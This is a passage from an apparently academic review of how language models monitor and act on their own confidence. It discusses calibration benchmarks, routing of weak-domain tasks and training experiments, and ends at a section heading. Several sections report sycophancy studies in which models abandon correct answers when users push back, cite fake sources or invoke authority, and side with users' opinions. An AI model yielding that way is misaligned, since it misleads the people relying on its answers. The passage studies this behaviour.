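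Oliveira (2026), in *The Metacognitive Probe*, makes a within-model gap the main result. The benchmark gave eight models 78 questions in five tasks, with scores as of 16 April 2026. Two of the tasks measure how models use confidence. In one, the model answers 24 questions with a number, such as how many subway stations New York has, and rates its confidence from 1 to 10. Its score depends on the correlation r between confidence and being right:

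score = 100 × (r + 1)/2

A model whose confidence is unrelated to its accuracy scores 50. In the other task, the model answers 12 factual questions and gives its confidence from 0 to 100. Its score is based on the Brier score, minus up to 30 points for using too narrow a range of confidence.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88 on the first task, the best of the eight, and 41 on the second, the worst. Oliveira interprets the 47-point gap as a failure to adjust confidence from one question to another, even though the model adjusts it well within the first task. Flash stated 100% confidence on 11 of the 12 facts and 95% on the other. A system that called in a person whenever confidence fell below 80% would have missed all of Flash's mistakes on these facts.

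The gap is between scores on two different scales. The first measures sensitivity, while the second combines accuracy, calibration and the spread of the confidence ratings. Flash could therefore score differently on the two tasks even if its metacognitive ability were the same on both. The tasks also use different questions, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of either the measure or the subject matter.

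The penalties add to the gap, and Oliveira set their thresholds after seeing the data. The formula is:

penalty = 20 × max(0, 1 − s/s₀) + 10 × max(0, 1 − w/w₀)

Here s is the standard deviation of the model's confidence ratings, w is the difference between its highest and lowest ratings, and s₀ and w₀ are the thresholds. Flash's gap ranged from 30 to 56 points as the thresholds varied. Flash's published answers give a score of 67 before penalties, and the formula can subtract at most 30, so the lowest possible score is 37. Yet the list of alternatives includes a score of 32. The paper also reports the score before penalties as 60, which doesn't match the published answers.

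Two of Flash's four errors were correct answers marked wrong. It named the correct winners of the 1998 Nobel Prize in Physics but included a middle initial, and it wrote "Lord Ismay" where the answer key had "Hastings Ismay". Counting both as right raises its score before penalties to 83, only about 5 points below its score on the other task. With penalties, it would score about 57, level with Gemma 3 27B and above Qwen's 53.

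Oliveira argues that accuracy alone can't explain Flash's low score, because DeepSeek R1 also got 8 of the 12 facts right and scored 62. But under the scoring formula, R1 could have scored 62 only with 11 right answers. It stated the same confidence every time, so it lost the full 30 points and must have had 92 before penalties. Flash, R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen all gave the same or nearly the same confidence rating for every answer, and they differ on this task mainly in how many answers the program marked right.

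Without the penalties, a model could do well by claiming certainty on easy questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro would score 92 while stating the same confidence on every fact. The penalties also affect the correlation between the two tasks' scores. Across the eight models, it is −0.52 without penalties (interval −0.90 to 0.29) and zero with them.

The Probe's reliability figures come from 69 human volunteers who took a 30-question version. Oliveira measured how far they agreed on each question using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. The 12-fact task scored 0.66, above the required 0.25, while the other four tasks scored below 0.15. No task met both this requirement and the required 90% raw agreement. Oliveira attributes the low values to ambiguous marking rules and describes the benchmark as exploratory.

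Rerunning the same questions gave identical outputs for some models and a correlation of 0.93 for the others, but this doesn't show whether the models' scores would hold up with new questions. An analysis of all five tasks produced a first component with an eigenvalue of 2.14. Random scores for eight models can produce a larger eigenvalue even with four tests, so neither the components nor Oliveira's division between confidence within tasks and confidence across tasks has much statistical support.

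### Transfer and combined tasks in MIRROR

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) measures transfer with a separate set of tasks. (This is Jason Wang, who was not involved in the work on decoupling metacognition from cognition.) Between January and March 2026, Wang tested 16 models, most with open weights, ranging from Llama 3.2 3B to DeepSeek R1. They answered up to 5,000 multiple-choice questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social understanding. The answers provided a record of each model's accuracy by domain.

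Wang measured self-knowledge in five ways. The model could bet 1 to 10 points on its answer, skip a question for a guaranteed point, choose between an easy and a hard question, or call on a tool or an expert. In the fifth format it answered freely, and a program looked for signs of doubt such as hedging. If all five reflect one kind of self-knowledge, they should identify the same questions as hard for a model. For the eight models with enough data, the average rank correlation between formats ranged from −0.06 to 0.36, with a mean of 0.09. Because the formats correlate so weakly with each other, low correlations with measures of other abilities would be weak evidence that self-knowledge is separate from those abilities.

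For the transfer test, each model attempted about 150 tasks that depend on a skill from one of the eight domains without naming it. The transfer index asks whether the model's confidence on a task follows its earlier accuracy in the hidden domain:

transfer index = average over formats of |ρ(accuracy in the hidden domain, confidence on the task)|

Eleven models scored between 0.019 and 0.175. Wang concludes that self-knowledge stays within single domains.

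Taking the absolute value of the correlation complicates that conclusion. A model that is less confident where it is stronger still receives a positive transfer score, and chance alone produces a score above zero. With 150 independent tasks, two unrelated sets of numbers have an average absolute rank correlation of about 0.065, and three of the 11 models fall below that. The true chance level is probably higher, because a model's accuracy takes only one value per domain and tasks from the same domain are not independent.

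A low index also doesn't necessarily mean that self-knowledge failed to transfer, because a model with no self-knowledge in any domain would have an equally low index. The index compares confidence in the new task with accuracy in the old domain, but doesn't measure whether the model's confidence was informative in the old domain. A high index might reflect a sense, shared by all models, of which domains are hard.

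Another experiment asked whether models can predict their performance on tasks that combine two domains. Before each task, the model stated how confident it was that it would answer correctly. The compositional error is the extra gap between prediction and result, compared with a single domain:

compositional error = average of (|predicted − actual| on the combined task − |predicted − actual| in the first domain)

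The errors ranged from 0.500 to 0.943 in the first version (about 25 tasks and 15 models) and from 0.434 to 0.758 in the second (112 tasks and 16 models). Wang calls this a universal failure.

Models were clearly overconfident in the second version: their average confidence was always above 73%, but none got as many as 54% of the tasks right. The formula may exaggerate the problem, though. A model that answers a task once is either right or wrong, so "actual" is 1 or 0. If it states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its average gap is still 0.42 (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). If the single-domain gap instead uses averages over many questions, it will be close to zero for this model. The model would then have an error of about 0.42 despite being perfectly calibrated, which is nearly as large as the smallest error in the second version.

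Transfer and the prediction of combined tasks both seem to require a model to apply what it knows about itself in a new setting. Across the 11 models with both scores, the rank correlation between the transfer index and the first version's compositional error is −0.25 (approximate 95% interval −0.74 to 0.42). Lower error is better, so if anything, models that do better on one tend to do better on the other. With the second version's published errors, which cover eight of these models, the correlation is +0.33, which suggests the opposite.

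The scores are probably too unstable for either figure to mean much. Across the 12 models with published errors for both versions, the models' errors in predicting their own performance correlate at only 0.13 between the first set of tasks and the second.

### Acting on known weaknesses

Wang's main experiment tests control more directly by telling models where they are weak. Each model worked through 597 tasks, 297 of which were the same for every model. Each task has two parts from different domains. The model could answer a part itself, use a tool or defer to someone else. A domain counts as weak if the model's accuracy there was below its own median. The confident failure rate covers only those domains:

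confident failure rate = weak-domain parts the model answers itself and gets wrong / all weak-domain parts

Each model worked under four conditions. The failure rates below are averages over all 16 models. The last two columns come from published results for 11 of them and cover all domains.

| Condition | Confident failure rate | Parts the model answers itself | Share of those it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
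| No information about itself | 0.600 | 90% | 36% |
| The model sees its own scores | 0.605 | 85% | 37% |
| It also gets an instruction to act on them | 0.514 | 77% | 38% |
| An outside program sends weak-domain parts elsewhere | 0.143 | 46% | 46% |

Showing a model its own scores did not change its failure rate. The instruction reduced the rate somewhat, and the outside program cut it by 76%. Wang concludes that the bottleneck is control, not monitoring.

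The second condition is the best evidence for this conclusion. Wang gave the models information about their weaknesses, so an inability to detect those weaknesses can't fully explain why they carried on. But the scores alone didn't establish what the models should do. A model can reasonably answer in a domain where it scores below its own median, and about half of any model's domains will count as weak by this definition. Failures fell when Wang added an instruction.

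The large drop in the last condition is mostly due to how the rate is defined. The rate counts only failures in weak domains, and the program takes exactly those parts away from the model. A router that always worked would bring the rate to zero whatever the model's abilities, as it does in Wang's simulations. The result is useful to someone building such a system, but it can't show whether the model has control.

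The benefit to users depends on how often the people and tools that take over parts of a task from the model get them right. If they always do, overall success rises from 43% to 75% across the 11 models. In a separate test, they were right only 50% of the time, and success rose from 37% to 47%. The model would have got about 39% of the parts that the program sent elsewhere right itself. All the extra help went to domains where the model was weak, so the gain partly reflects differences in accuracy between domains.

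In terms of the earlier distinction, the last two columns of the table suggest that the models' problem with control was mainly where they set the threshold for giving up a part. In the third condition, they gave up about 13 more parts in every 100 than in the first, and would otherwise have got roughly 27% of those right. The router took away 44 more parts in every 100, of which the models would have got 26% right. On average, then, the models chose which parts to give up about as well as the router did, but gave up far fewer. This is only a rough estimate, since a model may answer the same part differently under a different prompt.

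Other figures in the paper suggest that monitoring may be weak too. Wang simulated a router that passes on the parts the model is least confident about, at the same overall rate as the domain router. It passed on 48% of all parts and caught about 50% of the failures in weak domains, compared with the 48% that random selection would have caught. Adjusting the confidence ratings raised the figure to only 52%, although in one format the unadjusted router reached 56%. If models' confidence barely predicts which parts they will fail, their failure to act on it isn't purely a failure of control.

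Wang also tests whether a measure of self-knowledge, the MIRROR gap, predicts confident failures. The gap is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it bets and when it answers freely. With accuracy held constant, the gap doesn't predict confident failures (partial correlation −0.04), which Wang calls a dissociation. Raw accuracy does predict them (−0.39 across subcategories of questions). But the gap only compares accuracies, so it doesn't measure confidence, and because it can't be negative, its positive value in every model isn't evidence of overconfidence.

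The transfer index is a somewhat better proxy for self-knowledge. Across 11 models, its correlation with the confident failure rate is 0.17, with an interval from −0.48 to 0.70. A positive correlation would mean that models with better transfer tend to have higher confident failure rates, but the interval is wide enough to include a strong negative one.

The paper's figures are sometimes inconsistent. The text gives the highest failure rate as 0.937, for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the results table lists 1.000 for DeepSeek V3. The 16 rates in that table average 0.655, not 0.600. Other analyses in the paper put the reduction from routing at between 53% and 73%, partly because failed requests left 28% of this experiment's records missing. The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less certain than the 76% figure implies.

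Twenty people who took part in a pilot had no confident failures. They had scored the maximum on the earlier questions, so they probably had few errors to act on. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether people control their answers better than models do.

### Scores for behaviour under pressure

*MIRROR* includes several tests of pressure as well. The one with the clearest design puts a misleading statement before or after a question and compares the model's signals of confidence with those for the same question without it. The score is:

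robustness = average of (1 − |mean confidence with pressure − mean confidence without|)

Fourteen models scored between 0.937 and 0.991, where 1 means no change. Claims that experts agree had the largest effect (an average of 0.960), followed by calling the question extremely hard (0.963). Claims about what most people answer (0.981) and calling the question easy (0.982) had smaller effects.

These high scores measure only changes in confidence, so they don't show that models keep correct answers under pressure. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out, so a model that became 30 points more confident on half the questions and 30 points less confident on the other half would get a perfect score. Averaging over several formats also hides low scores in particular cases. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.937 overall but only 0.59 on its bets when the prompt appealed to authority.

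A second score measures sensitivity to flattery and criticism. It divides how far a model's judgements move when the prompt suggests that an evaluator feels positively or negatively by how far they move after neutral remarks about difficulty. A ratio above 1 means that the evaluator's attitude has the larger effect. The ratios run from 0.02 for DeepSeek R1 to 6.17 for Gemma 3 12B, and Wang reports that 9 of the 12 models with enough data exceed 1.2. The ratio correlates with the robustness score at −0.28 over 14 models (interval −0.71 to 0.29). A negative correlation would be expected if both scores measured resistance to pressure, but this estimate is too uncertain to show that both measure it.

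In a third test, models had to notice that a question rested on a false premise. Ten of the 16 models, including the smallest, caught every false premise, while Gemini 2.5 Pro caught none. DeepSeek R1 had the lowest confident failure rate but caught only 13%. Wang presents this as a contrast between caution and error detection. But the score covers only the 110 questions with false premises, not the 110 sound ones, so a model that objected to every question would get full marks.

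### From confidence to bets

Researchers can also observe control through betting, because the right size of a bet depends on how likely the answer is to be correct. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), Ackerman avoids self-reports and borrows from research on animals, which can't describe their own confidence. He uses two games to test whether a model strategically uses what it knows about its own states. Leading models released since early 2024 show increasingly strong signs of assessing and using their confidence, but the ability is limited and depends on the context. This is evidence of some control, which a benchmark built to find failures may not detect.

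The *MetaLoop* benchmark tests how models monitor uncertainty, act on it and learn from feedback. Petrova and colleagues report that most of the models they tested produced usable confidence signals but did not act on them appropriately. Models with high accuracy often approved their own errors. The full paper has not yet appeared, so nobody can check how large the gap between confidence signals and action is, or how reliable each task is.

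People also failed to act consistently on their confidence. They were loss-averse, giving more weight to possible losses than to possible gains, whereas the models were overconfident. People had a clear advantage only in noticing when a question needed clarification.

If a bet wins or loses one point, someone who cares only about the expected result should accept it whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. A loss-averse person might refuse it at 70%, and an overconfident model might accept it at 40%. Both would bet badly, even if their confidence perfectly separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The fault may lie only in the threshold they use for accepting bets, as it may in *MIRROR*.

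A format can also hide any control a model has. Hou and colleagues found that many models chose their bet by the letter that stood for it. To tell a bad threshold from a lack of control, researchers would need to vary the stakes and check whether each model's bets follow its confidence at any of them. If they never do, the model has no usable link between monitoring and control, but a model that always bets too much still has one if it bets more often on its likelier answers.

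## Whether resistance to pressure goes with calibration

The betting games test whether a model acts on its confidence when nobody disputes its answer. Users often dispute answers, sometimes just by asking "Are you sure?" A model that can tell its right answers from its wrong ones, and uses that information, should keep the answers that are probably right and reconsider the others. Researchers mostly study failures to do this as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy.

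### Two errors

A model that is challenged can abandon a correct answer or keep an incorrect one. Suppose three models each answer 80 of 100 two-option questions correctly, and a user then disputes every answer.

| Model | Right answers abandoned (of 80) | Wrong answers corrected (of 20) | Answers changed | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | 2 | 0 | 2% | 78% |
| Discerning | 2 | 13 | 15% | 91% |
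| Indiscriminate | 12 | 3 | 15% | 71% |

The discerning and the indiscriminate model have the same flip rate, or share of answers changed. A benchmark that challenges only right answers would distinguish them but give the stubborn model the same score as the discerning one.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, combines both rates in a simple rule. If a is the accuracy before the challenge, k the share of right answers abandoned and c the share of wrong answers corrected, then

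change in accuracy = (1 − a) · c − a · k

Challenges therefore raise accuracy only if a is below c/(c + k), which is 96% for the discerning model and 50% for the indiscriminate one.

Published sycophancy rates don't always separate changes that correct a wrong answer from changes that abandon a right one. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on mathematical and medical questions and reported sycophancy in 58% of cases. As *FIGS* (2026) points out, that figure includes both kinds of change. *SycEval* reports corrections in 43.5% of cases, or three quarters of the reported sycophancy, which leaves about 15% of cases in which a model abandoned a right answer.

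### Ability or disposition

Putting pressure on a model tests the control side of metacognition only if the model decides whether to yield by weighing its confidence against the challenge. If training has simply inclined it to agree with people, the test measures that inclination, and the score is weak evidence of how well the model can judge its own answers.

The signal-detection scores d′ and c can separate judgement from readiness to yield if a test includes both valid and invalid critiques. Here the hit rate, H, is the share of wrong answers that the model revises after a valid critique, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of right answers that it revises after an invalid one. A high d′ means the model yields much more often to valid critiques than to invalid ones. A negative criterion c means it tends to yield whether or not the critique is valid, and a positive c means it tends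 to hold firm. (This c is not the correction rate in Lee's rule.)

| Relationship | Pressure tests control | Pressure tests a disposition |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in an answer and keeping it, within one model | Clearly positive | Weak |
| Yielding when right and yielding when wrong, across models | Weak or negative | Positive |
| Sensitivity and d′ for challenges, across models of equal accuracy | Positive | Near zero |
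| Calibration and keeping right answers, across models | Possibly negative | Near zero, unless training affects both |

Poor calibration can go with strong resistance to bad challenges, as in the last row, because an overconfident model that acts on its confidence will keep nearly all its answers, including the right ones. Sensitivity is a better test than calibration, because a model can use its confidence to decide which answers to defend only if that confidence differs between right and wrong answers. Yielding to users can also distort calibration scores directly. *PARROT* (2025) describes work by Sicilia and colleagues in which mirroring users' suggestions sometimes improved a model's apparent calibration.

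### Whether confidence predicts holding firm

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, measured confidence before applying any pressure. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose which of two latitudes belonged to a city, and the researchers took its confidence from the probabilities it gave the two options. A second prompt then gave Gemma another language model's answer and the chance, from 50% to 100%, that this answer was right. The researchers made up this adviser, so they could set both its answer and its accuracy. They showed Gemma its own first answer in some trials and hid it in others.

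The more confident Gemma had been, the less often it changed its answer. How much confidence it needed was a different matter. If Gemma's confidence is p, the adviser's accuracy is q and the two disagree, the chance that Gemma is right becomes

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Gemma should keep its answer when its confidence in that answer (p) is higher than the adviser's accuracy (q), because the answer is then more than 50% likely to be correct. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence had to be far higher than the adviser's accuracy before it was more likely to keep the answer than to change it.

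| Adviser's accuracy | Confidence at which keeping becomes more likely | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Gemma usually changed answers it held with 70% confidence when an adviser with 50% accuracy disagreed, even though that accuracy is no better than chance on two-option questions. On average, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreement moved it 1.1 times as far. A general habit of deferring to the adviser would have inflated both effects.

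Showing a model its own first answer had the opposite effect. Gemma changed its answer after 85% of disagreements when its first answer was hidden and 39% when it was visible. A visible answer raised Gemma's confidence even when the adviser gave no opinion. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. The visible condition is closer to a real conversation, since a model that can't see its first answer has no position to maintain. Because the advice came from another model, a tendency to please the user can't easily explain the overreaction.

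Confidence also predicts resistance when the challenge is an argument, at least in larger models. *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 on science and common-sense questions. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, gave in to invalid critiques on 81% of the right answers it was more confident about and 83% of those it was less confident about. For the largest, with 9 billion, the figures were 22% and 51%. Four models from one family are too few to establish a trend with size, but the difference within the largest model is substantial.

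Lee found a similar link with a challenge that contained no argument: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The test covered three Qwen3 models and OLMo-2 7B, none above 8 billion parameters. Among correct answers, initial confidence predicted which ones the model would keep, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.72 to 0.80. But Qwen3-4B still abandoned 11% of the correct answers to which it had given a probability of at least 90%, compared with 14% of all its correct answers.

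Initial confidence therefore predicts which answers a given model keeps under pressure, as the control reading requires. Part of this link may come from the shared sense of difficulty that Moran and Whiting found, because a model could be both unsure and easily swayed on questions that all models find hard. The link also doesn't show that well-calibrated models resist pressure better than others. Models could all be most likely to keep their most confident answers and still differ greatly in how many they keep.

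The link also depends on how researchers measure confidence. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, took four measures from the same conversations with Qwen2.5-7B. When a user just asked again, the model's stated confidence fell, although its accuracy hardly changed and the probability it assigned to the wording of its answer often rose. The probability it gave to its own answer being true barely moved unless the user proposed a wrong answer, and it fell by 0.85 on average when the model switched to that wrong answer.

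Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, concludes that stated confidence mostly reflects a model's readiness to commit to an answer, while log-probabilities follow correctness. If that is right, stated confidence could predict whether a model keeps its answer under pressure simply because both reflect the same commitment, even if the model can't detect its errors.

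### Judgement and readiness to yield

The study of the Qwen3.5 models also included two of Google's Gemma 4 models, and tested all six on 969 questions. Each model received a critique that identified its error when it was wrong, and one that described a nonexistent flaw when it was right.

| Model | Accuracy | Revises when wrong (H) | Revises when right (F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 47% | 99% | 82% | 1.55 | −1.69 |
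| Qwen3.5 2B | 59% | 99% | 87% | 1.06 | −1.67 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 69% | 96% | 52% | 1.65 | −0.88 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 79% | 92% | 36% | 1.79 | −0.54 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72% | 93% | 38% | 1.82 | −0.59 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 78% | 64% | 10% | 1.64 | +0.47 |

Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 26B are almost equally accurate, and the intervals around their d′ values overlap, but Qwen yields readily to critiques while Gemma tends to keep its answers. A benchmark with only invalid critiques would rank Gemma far ahead, although Gemma also rejected more than a third of the valid ones. The pair is good evidence that models with similar judgement can differ in how readily they yield, as the disposition reading predicts.

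All six models show some judgement, since their d′ values are clearly above zero, but the design can't show what they are judging. Valid critiques always went to wrong answers and invalid ones to right answers, so a model that ignored the critique's content and revised whenever its confidence was low would also get a positive d′. To tell whether a model is judging the critique or its own answer, researchers would need to give some wrong answers invalid critiques too.

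Other results also suggest that when models hold firm, it is partly regardless of whether they are right. *PRISM-VLM* (2026) ranked 42 vision-language models by the share of right answers they kept under pressure, and again by the share of all answers they kept. The two rankings correlated at 0.96. Some of this agreement arises because right answers count towards both measures, but if models differed greatly in how well they judged which answers to keep, the rankings should have differed more.

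Lee's results suggest that a model's response to a challenge depends on how much it can write before giving its final answer. When Qwen3-4B was limited to 96 tokens (word fragments), it corrected 12% of its errors and abandoned 8% of its right answers, and its accuracy fell slightly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%, and its accuracy rose by 5.7 points. Lee also trained a classifier on the model's internal activations to predict which wrong answers it would correct. With short replies, the classifier also helped to predict which right answers the model would abandon, as if one tendency to change answers drove both. With long replies, it didn't improve on predictions of abandonment based on the model's initial confidence.

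The gain may come more from the reasoning than from the challenge. The models gave their first answer without any reasoning, and Lee reports no condition in which they could reason at length without being challenged. Tran's results fit this explanation, because reasoning helps little with a forgotten fact. Qwen2.5-7B repeated 81 trivia errors when asked again. Further requests corrected two of them and a fresh conversation corrected none, but supplying the correct answer corrected 75% to 95%. When given the option to abstain, the model did so on 94% of these repeated errors, but also on 62% of the questions it had twice answered correctly. Since it abstained more often on the errors, it evidently had some information about them that was not apparent from its repeated answers.

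### Capability and training

More capable models tend to resist wrong suggestions better, at least among open models. Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein (2026), in *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy*, tested 14 open models on 42,608 factual questions, with and without a user's opinion in the same message. More accurate models were less likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion, with a correlation of −0.73. The confidence interval runs from −0.91 to −0.33 if the models are treated as independent, but they come from only four families. Larger models resisted wrong suggestions better but were no better at recovering from their own errors when the user's opinion was also wrong.

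Some of this yielding is probably instability. Models sometimes answered a question correctly alone and then wrongly after the user suggested the right answer, which can't be deference. This happened on about 4.5% of the questions they had answered correctly alone, and less accurate models did it more often (the correlation with accuracy was −0.80). When the user suggested a wrong answer, the rate was 19.5%. A weak model may therefore look sycophantic partly because its answers change with any change of prompt.

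Among stronger models, capability is a poor guide to how well a model resists pressure. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did best without pressure but reversed correct judgements in 18% of trials when users asserted something false. The rates for all the models ranged from 13% to 27.5%. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems along with a student's claim that the work was wrong. The models differed more in how well they resisted that claim than in their accuracy on the problems.

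Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the gap between sensitivity and resistance to pressure. In the trivia study described earlier, its self-reports separated known from unknown answers about as well as GPT-5.2's and better than Gemini 3 Flash's. But *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* cites a benchmark by Saadat and Nemzer in which its accuracy fell by 82 points after users told it that it was wrong. The tasks differed, so this single dissociation is only suggestive. A model with good sensitivity and a strong tendency to agree with users would produce both results.

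Training increases some kinds of agreement and reduces others. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open model families at each stage of training. The table gives sycophancy rates for the base model, which has learned only to continue text, and for the finished assistant.

| What the model does | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a right answer after rebuttals | 66% → 43% | 78% → 68% | 59% → 46% |
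| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 71% → 92% | 72% → 94% | 72% → 94% |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 41% → 75% | 53% → 87% | 48% → 74% |

After training, the models became firmer about facts but more agreeable about opinions and personal matters. If training had strengthened a single disposition to agree, the rate of agreement should have risen in all three areas. Better knowledge may have offset the inclination to agree when questions had right answers. The comparison with base models is rough because they often produce incoherent replies, which the researchers had to filter out.

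Yang and colleagues found that training models on people's preferences between answers, which researchers commonly blame for sycophancy, raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In five of the six increases in the table, most of the rise came earlier, when developers trained the models on example conversations.

### Users, majorities and false sources

If resistance reflected one ability to weigh evidence, a model that rejects a user's bad argument should also reject a majority's. *Do Language Models Know When to Change Their Mind?* tested this by adding the verdict of an invented panel of reviewers to each critique. When the panel voted five to two against the action that the critique supported, Qwen3.5 9B's d′ fell from 1.53 to −0.10, so it no longer distinguished valid critiques from invalid ones. Gemma 4 26B, which had looked stubborn, still distinguished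 them to some extent, with its d′ falling from 1.48 to 0.60. A majority verdict is some evidence in ordinary life, so a model should give it some weight, but not so much that the content of the critique stops mattering. Some models in *MEDLEY-BENCH* also followed a summary of the majority's view over the analyses behind it.

The source and wording of a claim also affect how models respond to pressure. In Seo and colleagues' test, presenting a wrong answer as something "we think" lowered accuracy by 29 points, while attributing it to an expert lowered it by 16. Whether users claimed expertise themselves or put the model under social pressure made almost no difference. Fanous and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers most often when the rebuttal included a fabricated citation, and corrected wrong answers most often when the user simply contradicted them. In *Talked Out of the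 Truth* (2026), five models that process images yielded more to authority than to social pressure in a single exchange, but more to social pressure when the pressure continued over several turns.

Correlations between ways of yielding to pressure vary just as much. *Benchmarking and Mitigating Sycophancy in Medical Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.74 between yielding to an expert's correction and yielding to emotional appeals, but −0.51 between yielding to authority and mimicking the user. According to *PARROT*, the tests in Syco-bench, which include taking the user's side and accepting delusions, correlate with one another at less than 0.3. Some kinds of yielding are evidently related, but a general tendency to agree doesn't explain them all.

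Resistance to pressure can depend on how a request ends. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) studied 106 models and found that those which resisted a leading "right?" still agreed when users stated the same preference without it. They also agreed more when the user sounded unsure. The paper suggests that if developers had trained models against one construction, a test using that construction would make the problem look solved. A good score on one kind of challenge may therefore reflect a habit tied to its wording and be unrelated to how well the model monitors its answers.

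## Experiments that change one ability and measure the others

Released models differ in size, training data and developer, so a correlation between two abilities across models can't show whether one depends on the other. Researchers can get better evidence by changing one ability in a single model and measuring the others. If training makes a model better at recognising its errors but no better at withdrawing them, monitoring and control are separable in that model, even if they are correlated across models.

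Separable abilities can still be strongly correlated. People with strong arms tend to have strong legs, because some people exercise more than others, yet press-ups build mainly the arms. A model's monitoring score m and control score k might likewise share a part g that reflects how thoroughly its developer trained it, while each also has a part of its own:

m = g + u

k = g + v

If the three parts are uncorrelated and g has four times the variance of either u or v, then m and k correlate at 4/(4 + 1), or 0.8. Training that increased only u would still raise m and leave k unchanged.

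Stated confidence can also change after training for different reasons. Training may give a model new information about which of its answers are right, or it may teach the model to state information it already had. Sensitivity rises in both cases, so a rise in sensitivity alone doesn't distinguish them. Training may also shift the confidence ratings up or down without adding information, which changes only calibration.

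### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to state their confidence more accurately. They asked a model each question ten times, counted how many answers matched the most common one, and looked up how often the model was right at that level of agreement. If eight of ten answers to an academic question matched, that answer might have only a 35% chance of being right, and the model learned to state a confidence close to 35%. It also learned to give its own most common answer, right or wrong, so the training taught it no new facts.

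The table shows GPT-4.1-mini before and after training on the first three sets of questions together.

| Questions | In training | Accuracy | Expected calibration error | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | Yes | 30% → 33% | 0.61 → 0.04 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Yes | 21% → 20% | 0.75 → 0.06 | 0.53 → 0.77 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | Yes | 49% → 48% | 0.42 → 0.08 | 0.75 → 0.86 |
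| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | No | 81% → 78% | 0.10 → 0.18 | 0.67 → 0.73 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | No | 69% → 68% | 0.23 → 0.18 | 0.71 → 0.75 |
| LegalBench (law) | No | 58% → 62% | 0.33 → 0.20 | 0.58 → 0.63 |

In the familiar domains, calibration and sensitivity improved greatly while accuracy barely changed, so neither is just a measure of accuracy. The calibration errors before training were larger than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers had removed many questions on which all ten answers agreed. In mathematics, removing them lowered the accuracy of the model's most common answers from 46% to 23%.

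In the new domains, the ROC area rose by 0.05 on average, less than a third of the gain in the familiar ones. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1-mini became more sensitive but worse calibrated, and Llama's calibration error also rose, from 0.08 to 0.18. Both models had trained on questions that were hard for them, so they may have learned a general level of confidence that was too low for an easier test.

In another version of the experiment, Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its rate of agreement directly, without converting it to a chance of being right. Its sensitivity was almost the same as with the conversion, but its calibration error was 0.27 higher on average. This separates calibration from sensitivity within one model, but the result is almost guaranteed by how the two are scored. The conversion changes the confidence values but mostly keeps their order, and the ROC area,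 which measures sensitivity, depends only on the order.

They also trained the models on a second task, choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. The target was the question on which the model's ten answers had agreed more. If the models use one sense of confidence for both tasks, training on either should help with the other. The table shows GPT-4.1-mini's average area under the ROC curve over three sets of questions. For comparisons, the area is the share of pairs in which the model picks the target.

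| Trained on | Rating, familiar domains | Rating, new domains | Comparing, familiar domains | Comparing, new domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither task | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Rating one answer | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Comparing two questions | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Both tasks | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the models learned rating and comparing as distinct routines. They base this mainly on results from the new domains, where both the task and the subject matter are unfamiliar to the model. In the familiar domains, transfer between the tasks was weak at best. Training on comparisons raised the area for ratings by 0.04, about a quarter of what direct training achieved, but Llama's fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.60.

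Rating and comparing are both forms of monitoring, and the training targets for both came from the same ten answers. If a model can still improve at one without the other, a failure to transfer is weak evidence that two skills belong to different abilities, because the model may only have learned a new way of responding to one kind of prompt. A failure to transfer between monitoring and control would be more informative if improvements in monitoring had first transferred between different ways of asking about confidence.

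Training GPT-4.1-mini on both tasks raised its scores on both in new domains. Training Llama on both improved its ratings but made its comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone. Joint training probably also gave the models more examples, which could account for part of the benefit.

### Rewards that depend on confidence

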